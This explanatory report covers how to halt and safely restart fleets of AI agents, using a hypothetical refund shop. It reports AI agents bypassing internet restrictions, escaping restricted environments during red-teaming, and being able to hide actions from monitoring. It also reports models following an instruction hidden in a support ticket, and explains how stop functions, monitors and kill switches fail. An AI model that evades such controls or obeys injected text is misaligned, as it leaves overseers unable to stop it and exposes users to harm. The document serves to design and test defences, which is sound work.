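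The control layer can prevent the overshoot by reserving the maximum cost before each call. Adding $2 to the $99 would bring spending to $101, which is over budget, so it refuses the first call. It refuses the other 19 agents' calls for the same reason, and spending stays at $99. After a successful call, the control layer replaces the reservation with the actual cost and releases the rest. It must check the balance and make the reservation in one indivisible step, or two agents could still reserve the same money. *Agent libOS* (2026) uses reservations of this kind and charges the maximum if it can't determine what happened to a call. Releasing the reservation could hide a cost that the provider later bills.

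Reservations can block calls that the budget could cover. Khan's simplest estimator set aside roughly four to six times what calls actually cost. Suppose a refund agent's call normally costs 40 cents but could cost $2. If all 20 agents make calls together, they need $40 in reservations, so the control layer starts refusing some of them once actual spending passes $60, even though the calls would normally cost only $8 in total. If each refusal triggered a lockdown, the shop would stop with nearly $40 of its $100 budget unspent. The control layer should instead make an agent wait while other reservations are open, and lock only if the next call still doesn't fit after they have settled. The shop also has to reword its trigger, because reservations keep spending from exceeding $100, and a rule that requires more than $100 in spending would never start a lockdown.

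More accurate estimates reduce the waste. Khan brought the reservation close to the actual cost by having the provider count the tokens first, but this added about one to two seconds to each call. Some models produce hidden reasoning that providers charge for but the usual limit on output length doesn't cover. The supposed maximum may be too low for those models, so Khan recommends relying first on the provider's own controls.

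Long calls also need checks while they are running. *Enhancing OLAP Resilience at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for database queries. LinkedIn's software makes a provisional charge when a query arrives, adds the measured use as the query runs, and can cancel running queries when the budget reaches zero. An agent that stops this way may leave a refund half finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore reserve part of the budget so that an agent can still write a handover note after a hard stop.

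The cloud provider's bill arrives too late to serve as the trigger. Amazon Web Services typically updates the data behind its budget alerts every 8 to 12 hours, so a runaway agent spending $100 an hour could spend about $1,000 before a $100 alert appeared. The control layer has to calculate costs itself from the tokens used and current prices, then compare its total with the bill later. PayPal's gateway does this within each request, but it records the cost only after the response, so overlapping requests can still pass the check against the same total. A spending check is also another component that can fail. In June 2025, a faulty quota checker caused a widespread Google Cloud outage.

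### Cheap actions with expensive results

The budget trigger did not help on the Tuesday, because the four bad refunds cost the shop $18,000 but only a few cents in model fees. If handling a refund costs 10 cents in model fees, the $69 left in the day's budget would have covered 690 refunds. At $4,500 each, the agents could have paid out about $3.1 million before the budget trigger stopped them.

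The obvious remedy is a second budget for the refunds themselves. If the shop normally pays out $6,000 a day, a daily limit of $15,000 would have stopped the agents at the third or fourth bad refund, even without a monitor. But a spending limit can't prevent harm that involves little or no spending. An agent that e-mails the customer database to a stranger makes one cheap call and issues no refunds, so it would exceed neither budget.

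A risk budget can cover some of these actions by giving each type a number of points, perhaps 1 for a small refund and 50 for exporting customer records. The protection depends on how well those points are set. In LoopHarness, an action that passes the authorisation rules uses none of the risk budget unless there is evidence of an attack, because a long series of legitimate actions would otherwise halt the system. Refunds of $4,500 that the rules allow would therefore use none of the budget, however many the agents paid.

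## Whether a halt order really stops the agents

A trigger only gives the order to halt. Even if the refund shop's monitor, integrity checks and budget all work perfectly, the agents may already have started work that carries on without them. A lockdown has to deal with six things:

| What can continue | Example in the refund shop | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's next step | An agent asks the model what to do next | The control layer refuses the request |
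| An in-flight action | A refund has reached the payment service | The payment service, if it isn't too late |
| A queued job | A separate program pays out a list of refunds every hour | That program checks the lock before each payment |
| A sub-agent, which another agent has started | A second agent is handling half of a large order | The control layer passes the halt on |
| A scheduled restart | A maintenance program mistakes the stopped agent for a crashed one and starts it again | The restarted agent finds the system locked |
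| A valid credential | A forgotten script still has the password for payments | The payment service rejects the password |

Ending the agent's program takes care of only the first row. Suppose the fourth bad refund went through these steps:

1. At 10:15:00, the agent requests a $4,500 refund, and the control layer passes the request on.
2. At 10:15:01, the payment service accepts it and adds it to the next batch for the bank.
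3. At 10:15:02, the monitor reports the fourth anomaly, and the lockdown starts.
4. At 10:15:03, the control layer ends the agent's program.
5. At 10:30, the payment service sends the batch, and the customer gets $4,500.

Stopping the agent doesn't recall the refund instruction, because the agent has no part in the last step. The shop could still keep the money by asking the payment service to cancel the refund before 10:30. The control layer should do this automatically for every refund that hasn't gone to the bank, using a credential that the agents don't have. After 10:30, the shop can only ask the customer to pay the money back.

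### What six frameworks do after a stop

Many developers rely on the stop functions built into their agent framework. *Stop Means Stop* tested these functions in six frameworks against a contract with four clauses:

1. While a run is waiting for a person's approval, none of its controlled actions executes.
2. An action that the person rejects never executes.
3. When a run resumes, it executes each action at most once.
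4. Once the caller has learned that a run was cancelled or timed out, no further action of that run takes effect.

An action counts as executed once the tool can no longer reverse it, for example when a request captures a payment. The frameworks don't formally guarantee any of the clauses, which the study derives from function names, documentation and advice to developers. The study treats a violation as a mismatch with what operators expect, not necessarily a bug.

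The study's tests, called probes, used no AI model, so any failure had to come from the surrounding software. Each probe was a small workflow of ordinary functions that wrote to a log when an action became final. The researcher decided beforehand which result would count as a violation. The cancellation probe, for instance, started a slow tool, cancelled the run, and checked whether the tool's action appeared in the log after the framework had confirmed the cancellation.

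| Framework | Another action runs during an approval pause | Action repeats on resuming | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | No result | Yes | Yes, and the caller has to wait for it |
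| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cancellation matters most for a lockdown, and all six frameworks failed that test. In the five Python frameworks, cancellation failed when the tool ran on a worker thread, a separate strand of the program. The framework stopped waiting for the thread and reported the run as cancelled, but the thread kept running and finished its work. In three of the Python frameworks, the study also tested a tool written to give up control while it waits, and cancellation worked. It failed for the same kind of tool in LangGraph.js, because JavaScript can't interrupt such a task. An operator could therefore have two refund tools that look the same, only one of which stops when a halt is ordered.

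The timeout results suggest that better designs are possible. OpenAI's software does not let developers attach its built-in timeout to a tool the software cannot interrupt, so they discover the problem before any agent runs.

### Actions that run during an approval

According to the study, the failure in the approval column is the most serious. For example, a refund agent might request a $4,500 refund and, in the same turn, an e-mail telling the customer that the money is on its way. Only the refund needs approval, so the framework pauses it but sends the e-mail. If the supervisor then rejects the refund, the customer already has a written promise of $4,500.

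This happens because the approval suspends only its own branch of the workflow. In the study's 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that ran alongside the approval in the same step took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions after the approval on its own branch. A developer can therefore protect a payment by putting the approval directly before it, but this won't stop other actions in the same step. A quicker supervisor wouldn't stop them either, because they finish before the framework lets anyone answer the request.

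The study then tested four live models in LangGraph, with 300 runs per model, on three tasks that had proved likely to produce the problem. The workflow put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. The action went ahead during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. This happened every time a model requested the action together with another tool call.

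That 18% is high because the researcher chose the tasks and the layout. Across all ten tasks, GPT-4o produced the risky combination in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. This combination did not appear on τ-bench, an independent benchmark of customer service conversations for shops and airlines, where none of the 71 groups of tool calls that included an action requiring approval also included a harmless lookup. The models usually looked up several things at once and then acted one step at a time.

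However, GPT-4o requested two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 groups. On five kinds of task that clearly called for two separate actions, such as releasing software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Refunding a customer and sending a message is a task of this kind, so the shop can't assume the problem is rare. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do this more or less often.

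An attacker can also provoke the leak. In another test, a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund. GPT-4o followed it in the risky form in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. In all 121 cases, the refund went out during the approval pause.

The study also found 13 public reports of stop functions failing, all from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js or LlamaIndex. None described an action that ran while a person was still deciding whether to approve it, so the evidence for that failure comes only from tests. The live tests measured pauses for approval, so a full lockdown might fail more or less often. But a lockdown that only calls the framework's cancel function has a weakness that the probes found in every framework.

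### A gate between the agents and the world

The study's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every action with an outside effect must pass through. In the refund example, the framework would submit both the refund and the e-mail to SoundGate, which would hold them until the supervisor decided. SoundGate refuses rejected actions permanently and lets a repeated action through only once. After a cancellation, it also refuses anything the run submits later, so it blocks a payment from a worker thread that is still running after the framework has stopped waiting for it.

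With SoundGate, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked, and the gate also stopped the refunds from the attack. It added about one millisecond to each action and could admit about 12,000 actions a second. If the shop's 20 agents each made one refund every five minutes, the gate would handle four a minute, so customers wouldn't notice the delay. On τ-bench, it refused no legitimate actions. The gate's designer also ran these tests, and the mathematical proofs cover a model of the gate's core rather than the program itself. A comparison of the model and the program over 12 million operations found no difference.

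All these results depend on every action passing through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool's actions go unchecked. SoundGate can partly prevent this by having the operating system block network traffic that would bypass the gate, but a malicious tool could still act through shared files or memory on the same computer. The gate also can't recall a refund it admitted before the halt.

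Switching to a more robust framework isn't a full substitute. The study tried Temporal, an engine that records completed steps so that a program can resume after a crash. Temporal prevented repeated actions, but other branches still acted while one waited for approval. (Temporal's documentation includes no guarantee that waiting in one branch will pause the others.) A slow tool also finished its work after a cancellation, unless it regularly contacted the engine to check whether it should stop. Similarly, the refund shop's tool could check the lock before each refund in a long job, such as a batch of 50.

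### OpenAI's failed stop on 20 September

A halt can also fail because nobody carries it out, even when detection works and a person responds quickly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run contacted a public chatbot, although it wasn't supposed to have internet access. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

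But the run continued. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports OpenAI's explanation that the run should have stopped automatically, and that its failure to do so left people unsure whether it should have stopped at all. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert had the highest priority, OpenAI's rule gave the teams only 30 minutes to show that it was false or pause the run.

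An automatic stop that fails can be worse than having none, because people may assume the problem isn't serious if the system hasn't halted. In the refund shop, another two and a half hours at Tuesday's pace would add about 35 bad refunds, worth nearly $160,000. The shop can reduce this risk by having the control layer report the trigger and the completed halt separately. If the system doesn't reach the Locked state within, say, a minute of the trigger, an alarm should alert the person on duty that the stop has failed and must be completed by hand.

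OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but it was the first since the company had tightened its security after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, to resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done further red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's own systems. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that this was the second such pause in less than three months.

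OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days apparently run from the incident itself, since OpenAI decided on the wider pause only afterwards. During the red-teaming, OpenAI's agents found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. Such escapes make a halt harder, because stopping an agent's original machine may leave it running on another. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming.

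OpenAI announced the resumption only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had reported that in a pilot review earlier in the year they found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

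### Cutting off the model in 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI announced a central stop for its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a service that ends a job's access to model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), each research job registers with Control Room and attaches the identification number it receives to every request for model output. Before answering a request, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Control Room denies permission if a person or a monitor has stopped the job.

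*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because that software has fewer versions and changes less than the code of research teams' jobs. A job whose own code handles the stop badly therefore still can't keep using the model. If Control Room is unavailable, the models reject all requests.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so that Control Room can handle the volume of requests. In the refund shop, where a bad refund went out about every 260 seconds, a 35-second delay would let through another bad refund in about one of every seven halts. At Knight, the router would have built up about $86 million more in positions during the same delay. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

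A more basic limit of Control Room is that it stops the model's output but leaves the job's code running. If a refund agent had already written a script to pay 50 customers, the script could finish the list without calling the model again. SoundGate would block the payments, but the model would keep running and costing money. A shop that wants to stop both needs one check on the model's output and another on the actions its code takes.

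CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the switch. The company continuously checks for model software that might bypass Control Room, the same concern raised by the forgotten tool in SoundGate. A monitor can now stop a job directly through Control Room, but OpenAI still has to decide which alerts should trigger a stop, a question the people involved were unsure about on 20 September.

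### Passing the halt on to sub-agents

A framework's cancel function may not reach the agents that an agent has started. Suppose each of the shop's 20 agents starts three sub-agents, and each of those starts three more. The shop then has

20 × (1 + 3 + 9) = 260

agents to stop. If the control layer contacts them one after another and each takes a second, the last one stops more than four minutes after the first. A sub-agent near the end of the list could also start new agents that aren't on it. The control layer should therefore forbid new agents first and then stop the existing ones. If every agent's actions pass through a check of the same lock record, the halt takes effect for all 260 at once, and the control layer can end their programs afterwards.

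To pass on a halt this way, the control layer needs a complete record of which agent started which. A sub-agent missing from that record becomes an orphan when its parent stops, and may run for days with nobody waiting for its results. The usual protection is a lease, a permission to run that expires unless it is renewed. If the control layer gives every agent a 60-second lease and stops renewing leases at the lockdown, even agents missing from the record have to stop within a minute, provided something outside the agent enforces the expiry.

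It matters who renews the lease. If each agent renews the leases of those it started, the delays add up. A sub-agent can run for 60 seconds after the lockdown and renew its own sub-agent's lease just before it stops, which gives that one another 60 seconds. With a lease of T seconds, an agent d levels below the top can continue for up to

d × T

seconds, or three minutes at the third level. With direct renewal by the control layer, the limit is T at every level. A shorter lease stops orphans sooner, but a brief network fault is then more likely to stop healthy agents as well.

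### Credentials and network access

Revoking the agents' credentials protects against programs that nobody knew about, because the payment service rejects their requests. How fast this works depends on the credential. If the payment service checks the credential with a central server at each use, revocation takes effect immediately. Many services instead accept a signed token until it expires, without checking whether it has been revoked. If such a token has an hour left, a forgotten script could send about 14 more bad refunds at Tuesday's pace, or $63,000. With five-minute tokens, it could send one or two.

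The deny rule that AWS recommends for a quarantined agent works before the agent's token expires, because it changes what the agent's role may do. Whatever method the shop uses, the agents and the control layer need different credentials. If they share one, revoking it also stops the control layer from cancelling refunds in progress.

Cutting the network connection is broader still, because it stops traffic from agents, sub-agents and leftover scripts without anyone having to find them first. OpenAI gives an example from July 2026, when one of its models used real outside accounts during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. After security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, the institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. People did this in less than half the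 time OpenAI later took to stop a single run.

Isolated machines can't send cancellations or deliver their records to investigators. In the refund shop, the control layer should therefore run on another machine with its own connection to the payment service.

OpenAI now goes further in its research systems by providing no connection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, states that the company considers it responsible to train its frontier models without live internet access. The shop can't do the same because its agents have to reach the payment service, but it can limit them to that one address so that a faulty agent has fewer places to send anything before the halt.

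### Drills

Each of these measures can look complete on paper and still miss something, such as the hourly program that pays out queued refunds. The shop can find out by ordering a halt when nothing is wrong. It needs a test version of the payment service that accepts refunds without sending money, and a situation that covers all six rows of the first table:

1. One agent starts a refund that takes 30 seconds, and another adds a refund to the hourly queue.
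2. A third agent starts a sub-agent, and a maintenance program has orders to restart any agent that stops.
3. A leftover script holds a valid credential and tries to make a refund every ten seconds.
4. The tester reports four false anomalies to fire the trigger.
5. An hour later, the tester compares the payment service's own list with the time of the lockdown.

The shop passes if every refund after the lockdown is one that the control layer had listed as in flight. The agents' log isn't enough for this comparison, because the frameworks in *Stop Means Stop* confirmed cancellations while the actions were still in flight.

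One successful drill is weak evidence that a halt works, since a halt that works between two steps may fail in the middle of one. The tester should repeat the drill at random moments, and again after every update to the framework or its tools. Even 30 drills without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of almost 10%, because a halt that fails one time in ten has about a 4% chance of working 30 times in a row.

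Business Today reports that OpenAI tested its new monitoring on a recording of the Hugging Face attack. A replay like this can test whether the monitoring raises an alarm, but not whether a halt would have worked, because agents in a recording can't respond to a halt order.

In some drills, the tester should switch off the automatic stop without telling the person on duty. The alert then arrives but the agents keep working, as they did on 20 September, and the shop can measure how long the person takes to notice and stop them by hand.

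## What manual unlock and a logged reason achieve

After a halt takes effect, the refund shop's 20 agents stay stopped until a supervisor unlocks them. The manual unlock is meant to confirm that the cause is gone, break the cycle of retry and failure, make a named person answerable for the restart, and give the shop data for setting better thresholds.

Manual unlock limits how often agents restart, even when the supervisor clicks "unlock" without looking at anything. The click usually takes a few minutes to arrive, so the agents can't fail and restart hundreds of times a day, as they could behind a breaker that resets itself every five minutes. But nobody has checked the cause, and the person who answers for the restart knows nothing about the fault. The click may also make the logged data worse, because if she marks a real fault as a false alarm, the organization has a reason to raise a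 limit that was working.

Software can do part of the job. A test order can confirm that prices are right again, and the latch breaks the cycle even if nobody thinks about it. But a program can't be held accountable, and it can't recognise a cause its designers never thought of.

### Resetting a machine without starting it

Factories have dealt with the same problem in their machines. The international standard for emergency stops, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires a stop to last until a person deliberately resets it by hand. Until then, commands to start the stopped operations must have no effect. The reset must not start the machine, so the operator must give a separate start command. ISO (2006) lists the manual reset among the significant changes from the 1996 edition.

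Suppose a worker presses the emergency stop button because a colleague's sleeve has caught in a conveyor belt. If releasing the button started the belt, it could pull the colleague in again. Separating the reset from the start gives the operator time to look around while the belt is ready to run but still stationary. The Restarting state in the refund shop's table serves the same purpose.

A person triggers an emergency stop, but the shop's lockdown is automatic, which makes it more like a stop triggered by a safeguard, such as when someone walks through a light beam. Machinery rules are more flexible about these stops. The machine must stay stopped until it is safe to restart, but it needs a manual reset only if the risk assessment calls for one. Industrial practice therefore doesn't justify a manual unlock after every automatic halt. Where there is a manual reset, it must not work unless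 all the safeguards are working. The shop could copy this by refusing to unlock while its monitor is down.

Under *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a rule from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, workers who service a machine normally put a lock on its power switch that shows who fitted it. The same worker has to remove the lock, because anyone else might switch the power on while that worker is still inside the machine.

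As an exception, when a worker isn't available, the employer can have someone else remove the worker's lock under a documented procedure that is as safe as removal by its owner. The employer has to verify that the worker isn't on site, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and ensure that they know about the removal before they resume work there. In a letter reproduced by J. J. Keller (2000), OSHA accepts a master key only under this exception and calls "one person, one lock, one key" the preferred practice.

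In the refund shop, software applied the lock, so no worker owns it. But an engineer may still be changing the price database when the supervisor believes the repair is finished. Under OSHA's rule for groups, each worker adds a personal lock to a shared one and removes it when they finish work. The shop could similarly let everyone who joins the investigation place a hold, and keep the lock on until each person has lifted their own. At a shift change, the engineer would pass her hold to a colleague. If she went home and forgot it, the supervisor could follow the same three steps as an employer with an absent worker.

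US shipyards also have to keep a continuous log of these locks. The rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires the log to record the type and location of the equipment, who applied and removed the lock, and the dates they did so. It doesn't require a reason, which is usually obvious for planned maintenance but isn't known in advance for an automatic lockdown.

### Unlocking the refund shop

At 11:31 on Tuesday, the engineer corrects the price field, and a few minutes later she lifts her hold. The supervisor can now begin the unlock.

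The control layer first checks who is requesting the unlock. The supervisor must log in and press a security key, a small physical device. A password alone would be weaker, because an agent with access to the shop's files might have found it. An agent working in the supervisor's browser could also use her open session. The control layer refuses every unlock request made with an agent's credential and alerts the person on duty.

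Before she can unlock anything, the screen shows her each of the four refunds beside its order, the system changes from the past 24 hours, and the refunds in progress at 10:15. All four refunds are exactly 100 times the price, and the only system change was the overnight database update. This information should come directly from the records, because an agent summarizing them could misread the prices in the same way.

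The supervisor next chooses a cause from a short list (false alarm, fault repaired, fault passed without repair, or cause unknown) and explains it in her own words. Without the "unknown" option, people in a hurry would pick a false cause to get the system running. The shop can restart after an unknown cause, but it should do so more slowly and with a second person's agreement.

She also has to decide what to do with the refund requests that about 20 customers sent during the 85 minutes. She keeps their messages but deletes every amount that the agents calculated before the repair. The payment service confirms that the refund in progress at 10:15 went through, so no agent should send it again.

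The restart happens in stages:

1. An agent has to calculate the refund for the $45 sample order correctly.
2. One agent makes one real refund, and the supervisor checks the amount.
3. Five agents work for 20 minutes.
4. All 20 agents work.

Until 13:00, a single anomaly locks the system again. If the repair had a flaw that the sample order didn't reveal, the shop would probably lose one refund instead of four. OSHA's procedure for test-running a machine during a repair is similar. Workers clear the area, remove the locks, run the machine, cut the power and lock the machine again.

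The last decision is what an unlock should do to the counters. By 11:40, the four anomalies no longer count towards the limit, but they would have locked the system again immediately after an unlock at 10:20. The control layer should stop counting anomalies that a person has explained, but keep them in the record. It must leave the day's spending at $31, because resetting it would let a faulty agent spend another $100 after each unlock.

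The system should also keep its count of lockdowns after every unlock. If a supervisor keeps unlocking without finding the cause, and each unlock resets the usual limit, four more bad refunds go out each time, at a cost of $18,000. Manual unlocking then works like the breaker that resets itself, only more slowly. The shop can prevent this by requiring a second person at the third lockdown in a week.

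The finished record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Lockdown | No. 17, Tuesday, 10:15, all 20 agents |
| Trigger | 4 anomalies in 13 minutes |
| Harm found | 4 refunds of $4,500 instead of $45, or $17,820 too much |
| Cause | Fault repaired |
| Explanation | Overnight update delivered prices in cents, and agents read them as dollars. M. Lind corrected the field at 11:31. Sample order of $45 gave $45. |
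| In-flight actions | One refund, which the payment service confirms it has paid |
| Queued work | 20 customer messages kept, all old amounts deleted |
| Counters | 4 anomalies explained, spending still $31, limit of one anomaly until 13:00 |
| Unlocked by | R. Osei, supervisor, with security key, 11:40 |
| Was the halt justified? | Yes, and it had to cover all agents |
| Follow-up | M. Lind to block refunds above the price paid, by Friday |

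The explanation is the field that people can most easily fill with nothing. Compare two entries for the same lockdown:

- **Useless:** "Checked everything, looks fine now."
- **Useful:** "Overnight update delivered prices in cents, and agents read them as dollars. M. Lind corrected the field at 11:31. Sample order of $45 gave $45."

The first entry would fit any lockdown in any system. A colleague can check every statement in the second entry and might find one wrong. The second entry also suggests a way to prevent the next case, because a rule comparing refunds with the price paid would have caught all four.

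### OpenAI's restart surge

On the afternoon of 4 March 2026, requests to several OpenAI models failed or slowed down for about 30 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). A protective circuit breaker had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to models. During the pause, other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information about the system. When the breaker released and scheduling resumed, all the queued changes ran at once and took several of the engines that run the models out of service together. Engineers restored the service by reassigning capacity by hand.

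OpenAI doesn't say whether a person or a program released the breaker. Even a careful person might have caused the same surge, because releasing the breaker also started the queue. ISO's rule for machines forbids combining the release with a start. OpenAI is adding safeguards to prevent queued actions from running in large batches after a long pause. It also wants its software to detect when its information about the system is out of date, and wants staff to be able to see more easily what a breaker is doing.

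In the refund shop, a surge could outrun the trigger. Suppose the supervisor unlocks while the prices are still wrong, and each of the 20 agents immediately takes one of the 20 waiting messages. All 20 refunds could reach the payment service before the monitor has reported the fourth. The shop would lose

20 × $4,500 = $90,000,

or five times as much as in the original incident.

A rate limit prevents this with little delay. About 14 new refund requests arrive each hour. If the control layer allows 30 refunds an hour once all the agents are back, the queue shrinks by 16 an hour and clears in 75 minutes. The limit also gives the monitor two minutes to examine each refund before the next one.

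### Doctors who had to justify a prescription

The shop's form is based on the assumption that people decide more carefully when they have to write down a reason. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested this assumption with 248 doctors and other clinicians. It studied antibiotic prescriptions for colds, flu and similar infections, where guidelines advise against them.

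The researchers randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles to one or more of three measures, or to none, for 18 months. Under the first, the software prompted anyone who ordered such an antibiotic to write a justification, which colleagues could then read in the patient's record. If the clinician left it blank, the record showed that there was no justification. If the clinician cancelled the prescription, no note appeared. The second measure suggested other treatments on the screen, and the third was a monthly e-mail comparing each clinician with those who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

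| Group | Unnecessary prescriptions at the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with no measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Comparison e-mails | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points, not statistically significant |

Written justification reduced unnecessary prescribing, but it also fell by 11 percentage points in the control group, so about 60% of the fall in the justification group would probably have happened anyway. Every group received education about the guidelines, and the clinicians knew they were taking part in a study.

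In a smaller pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, none of the same three measures had a significant effect on the prescribing rate, although it fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across all participants. The pilot could easily have missed a moderate effect, because there were about 3,100 visits in the year of the trial and only some were for these infections.

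The benefit seen in the large trial also faded once the prompts stopped. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that over the following year, the rate in the justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while the rate in the group without any measure fell from 14.2% to 11.8%. (These figures come from a different statistical model, so they don't start exactly where the trial's figures end.) The gap shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6. Only the group that had received comparison e-mails still did significantly better. The prompt seems to have worked mainly at the moment of decision and had little lasting effect. That wouldn't matter much to the refund shop, which would keep its form permanently.

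Other differences matter more. The clinicians had a guideline, and the right decision was nearly always not to prescribe. A supervisor can't just refuse to unlock, because refunds have to resume eventually. The form helps her if it delays the unlock until she has found the cause. The clinicians also knew that colleagues might read their reasons. That may be much of why the prompt worked, and the form loses this benefit if nobody reads the shop's log.

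### Drug alerts that doctors override

When software asks for reasons too often, people stop giving real reasons. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.4 million alerts from prescribing software at two Saudi hospitals over 31 months. For inpatients, the software raised more than three alerts for every drug doctors ordered. Doctors overrode 95.2% of all alerts.

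The software required a reason for each override, but its menu let doctors avoid giving one. In 37.7% of overrides they chose the entry for no reason, and in another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which isn't a reason. They typed their own text in only 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of these 13,461 entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 79% appropriate. Nearly 80% of all alerts were about duplicate drugs, and a doctor could trigger several by making up one dose of a blood thinner from tablets of different strengths. But in one group of allergy alerts, only 43% of the overrides were appropriate. Frequent harmless warnings may lead doctors to dismiss dangerous ones too.

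In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied medical practices in the Boston area where the software's designers had already removed many unimportant warnings about drug combinations. Doctors there overrode 60% of the alerts that required a decision. The lower rate is consistent with fewer false alarms making people more attentive, but the hospitals and types of alert also differed.

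The reasons in this study looked better than those in Saudi Arabia, but many did not match the patients' records. The researchers checked 121 acceptable overrides in which the doctor had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, and the records showed that monitoring in only 43 (35.5%). Doctors also chose "other" without explaining it in 80 cases, but the researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of them. The log entry alone therefore can't establish whether a decision was careless or whether the doctor did what the entry promised.

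Typed reasons can still be useful when they concern a specific problem. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covered warnings about high blood pressure in kidney patients. Users overrode about 60% of them and left 98 comments. Some wrote that another doctor was responsible, that the patient couldn't tolerate the suggested drug or that the alert disrupted their work. A designer can act on each of these reasons, for example by sending the alert to the other doctor.

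A supervisor who sees one false lockdown every nine or ten days is in a very different position from the Saudi doctors, whose hospitals produced about 4,700 alerts a day. Alerts also interrupt doctors during other work, whereas unlocking is the supervisor's main task at that moment. She would probably be less careless than the override studies suggest. Those studies apply better to systems that ask a person to approve individual actions, or to the shop with 200 agents and 31 false halts a day.

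### Keeping the unlock from becoming routine

People can unlock a system carelessly even when they rarely have to do it. At 11:40, 20 customers are waiting, and a manager may be asking when the refunds will resume. Even without such pressure, people miss danger. In Anthropic's test of coding approvals, professional testers caught only 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands.

The most promising remedy is to reduce false halts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians overlook alerts that could prevent harm. Good unlock records can break this habit by showing which false alarms share a cause. Suppose an engineer learns from the records that damaged attachments cause half of the shop's false anomalies, and fixes the monitor to ignore them. Because a lockdown takes four anomalies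 close together, the same Poisson calculation as before then gives one false lockdown about every four months instead of every nine or ten days. This prevents more than 90% of the false lockdowns and gives the supervisor more reason to take the remaining lockdowns seriously.

Requiring a second person to approve a restart can catch a hasty decision. AWS recommends this for restoring agents because it helps prevent premature reactivation, and it also recommends that restoration follow an auditable procedure. Suppose a supervisor under pressure approves half of all unsafe restarts. If a second person makes the same mistake equally often but independently, only a quarter of unsafe restarts get through. If the second person approves whatever the first approved, the rate stays at one half and the extra step only lengthens the halt. The second person should therefore see the evidence and write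 down a cause before reading the first person's explanation.

Finding a second person to approve a restart may take hours at night, so the shop should require one only in the most doubtful cases. An integrity failure is one of them, because the person who altered a file could otherwise also approve the restart. The second person should have had no part in the change.

A later review can catch mistakes without delaying the restart. OSHA requires lock procedures to be inspected at least once a year by an authorised employee other than those using the procedure being inspected. In the refund shop, someone who never unlocks the system could pick five records every three months and compare them with the payment service's list. Promises need separate follow-up, because so few of the Boston doctors kept theirs. If the record includes a promise that M. Lind will add a rule by Friday, the control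 layer can open a task for her and notify the supervisor if it is still open on Monday.

The comparison e-mails that helped doctors would be harder to use with supervisors. With around 40 lockdowns a year, each supervisor makes too few decisions for a fair comparison. Ranking supervisors by speed would also reward those who check the least.

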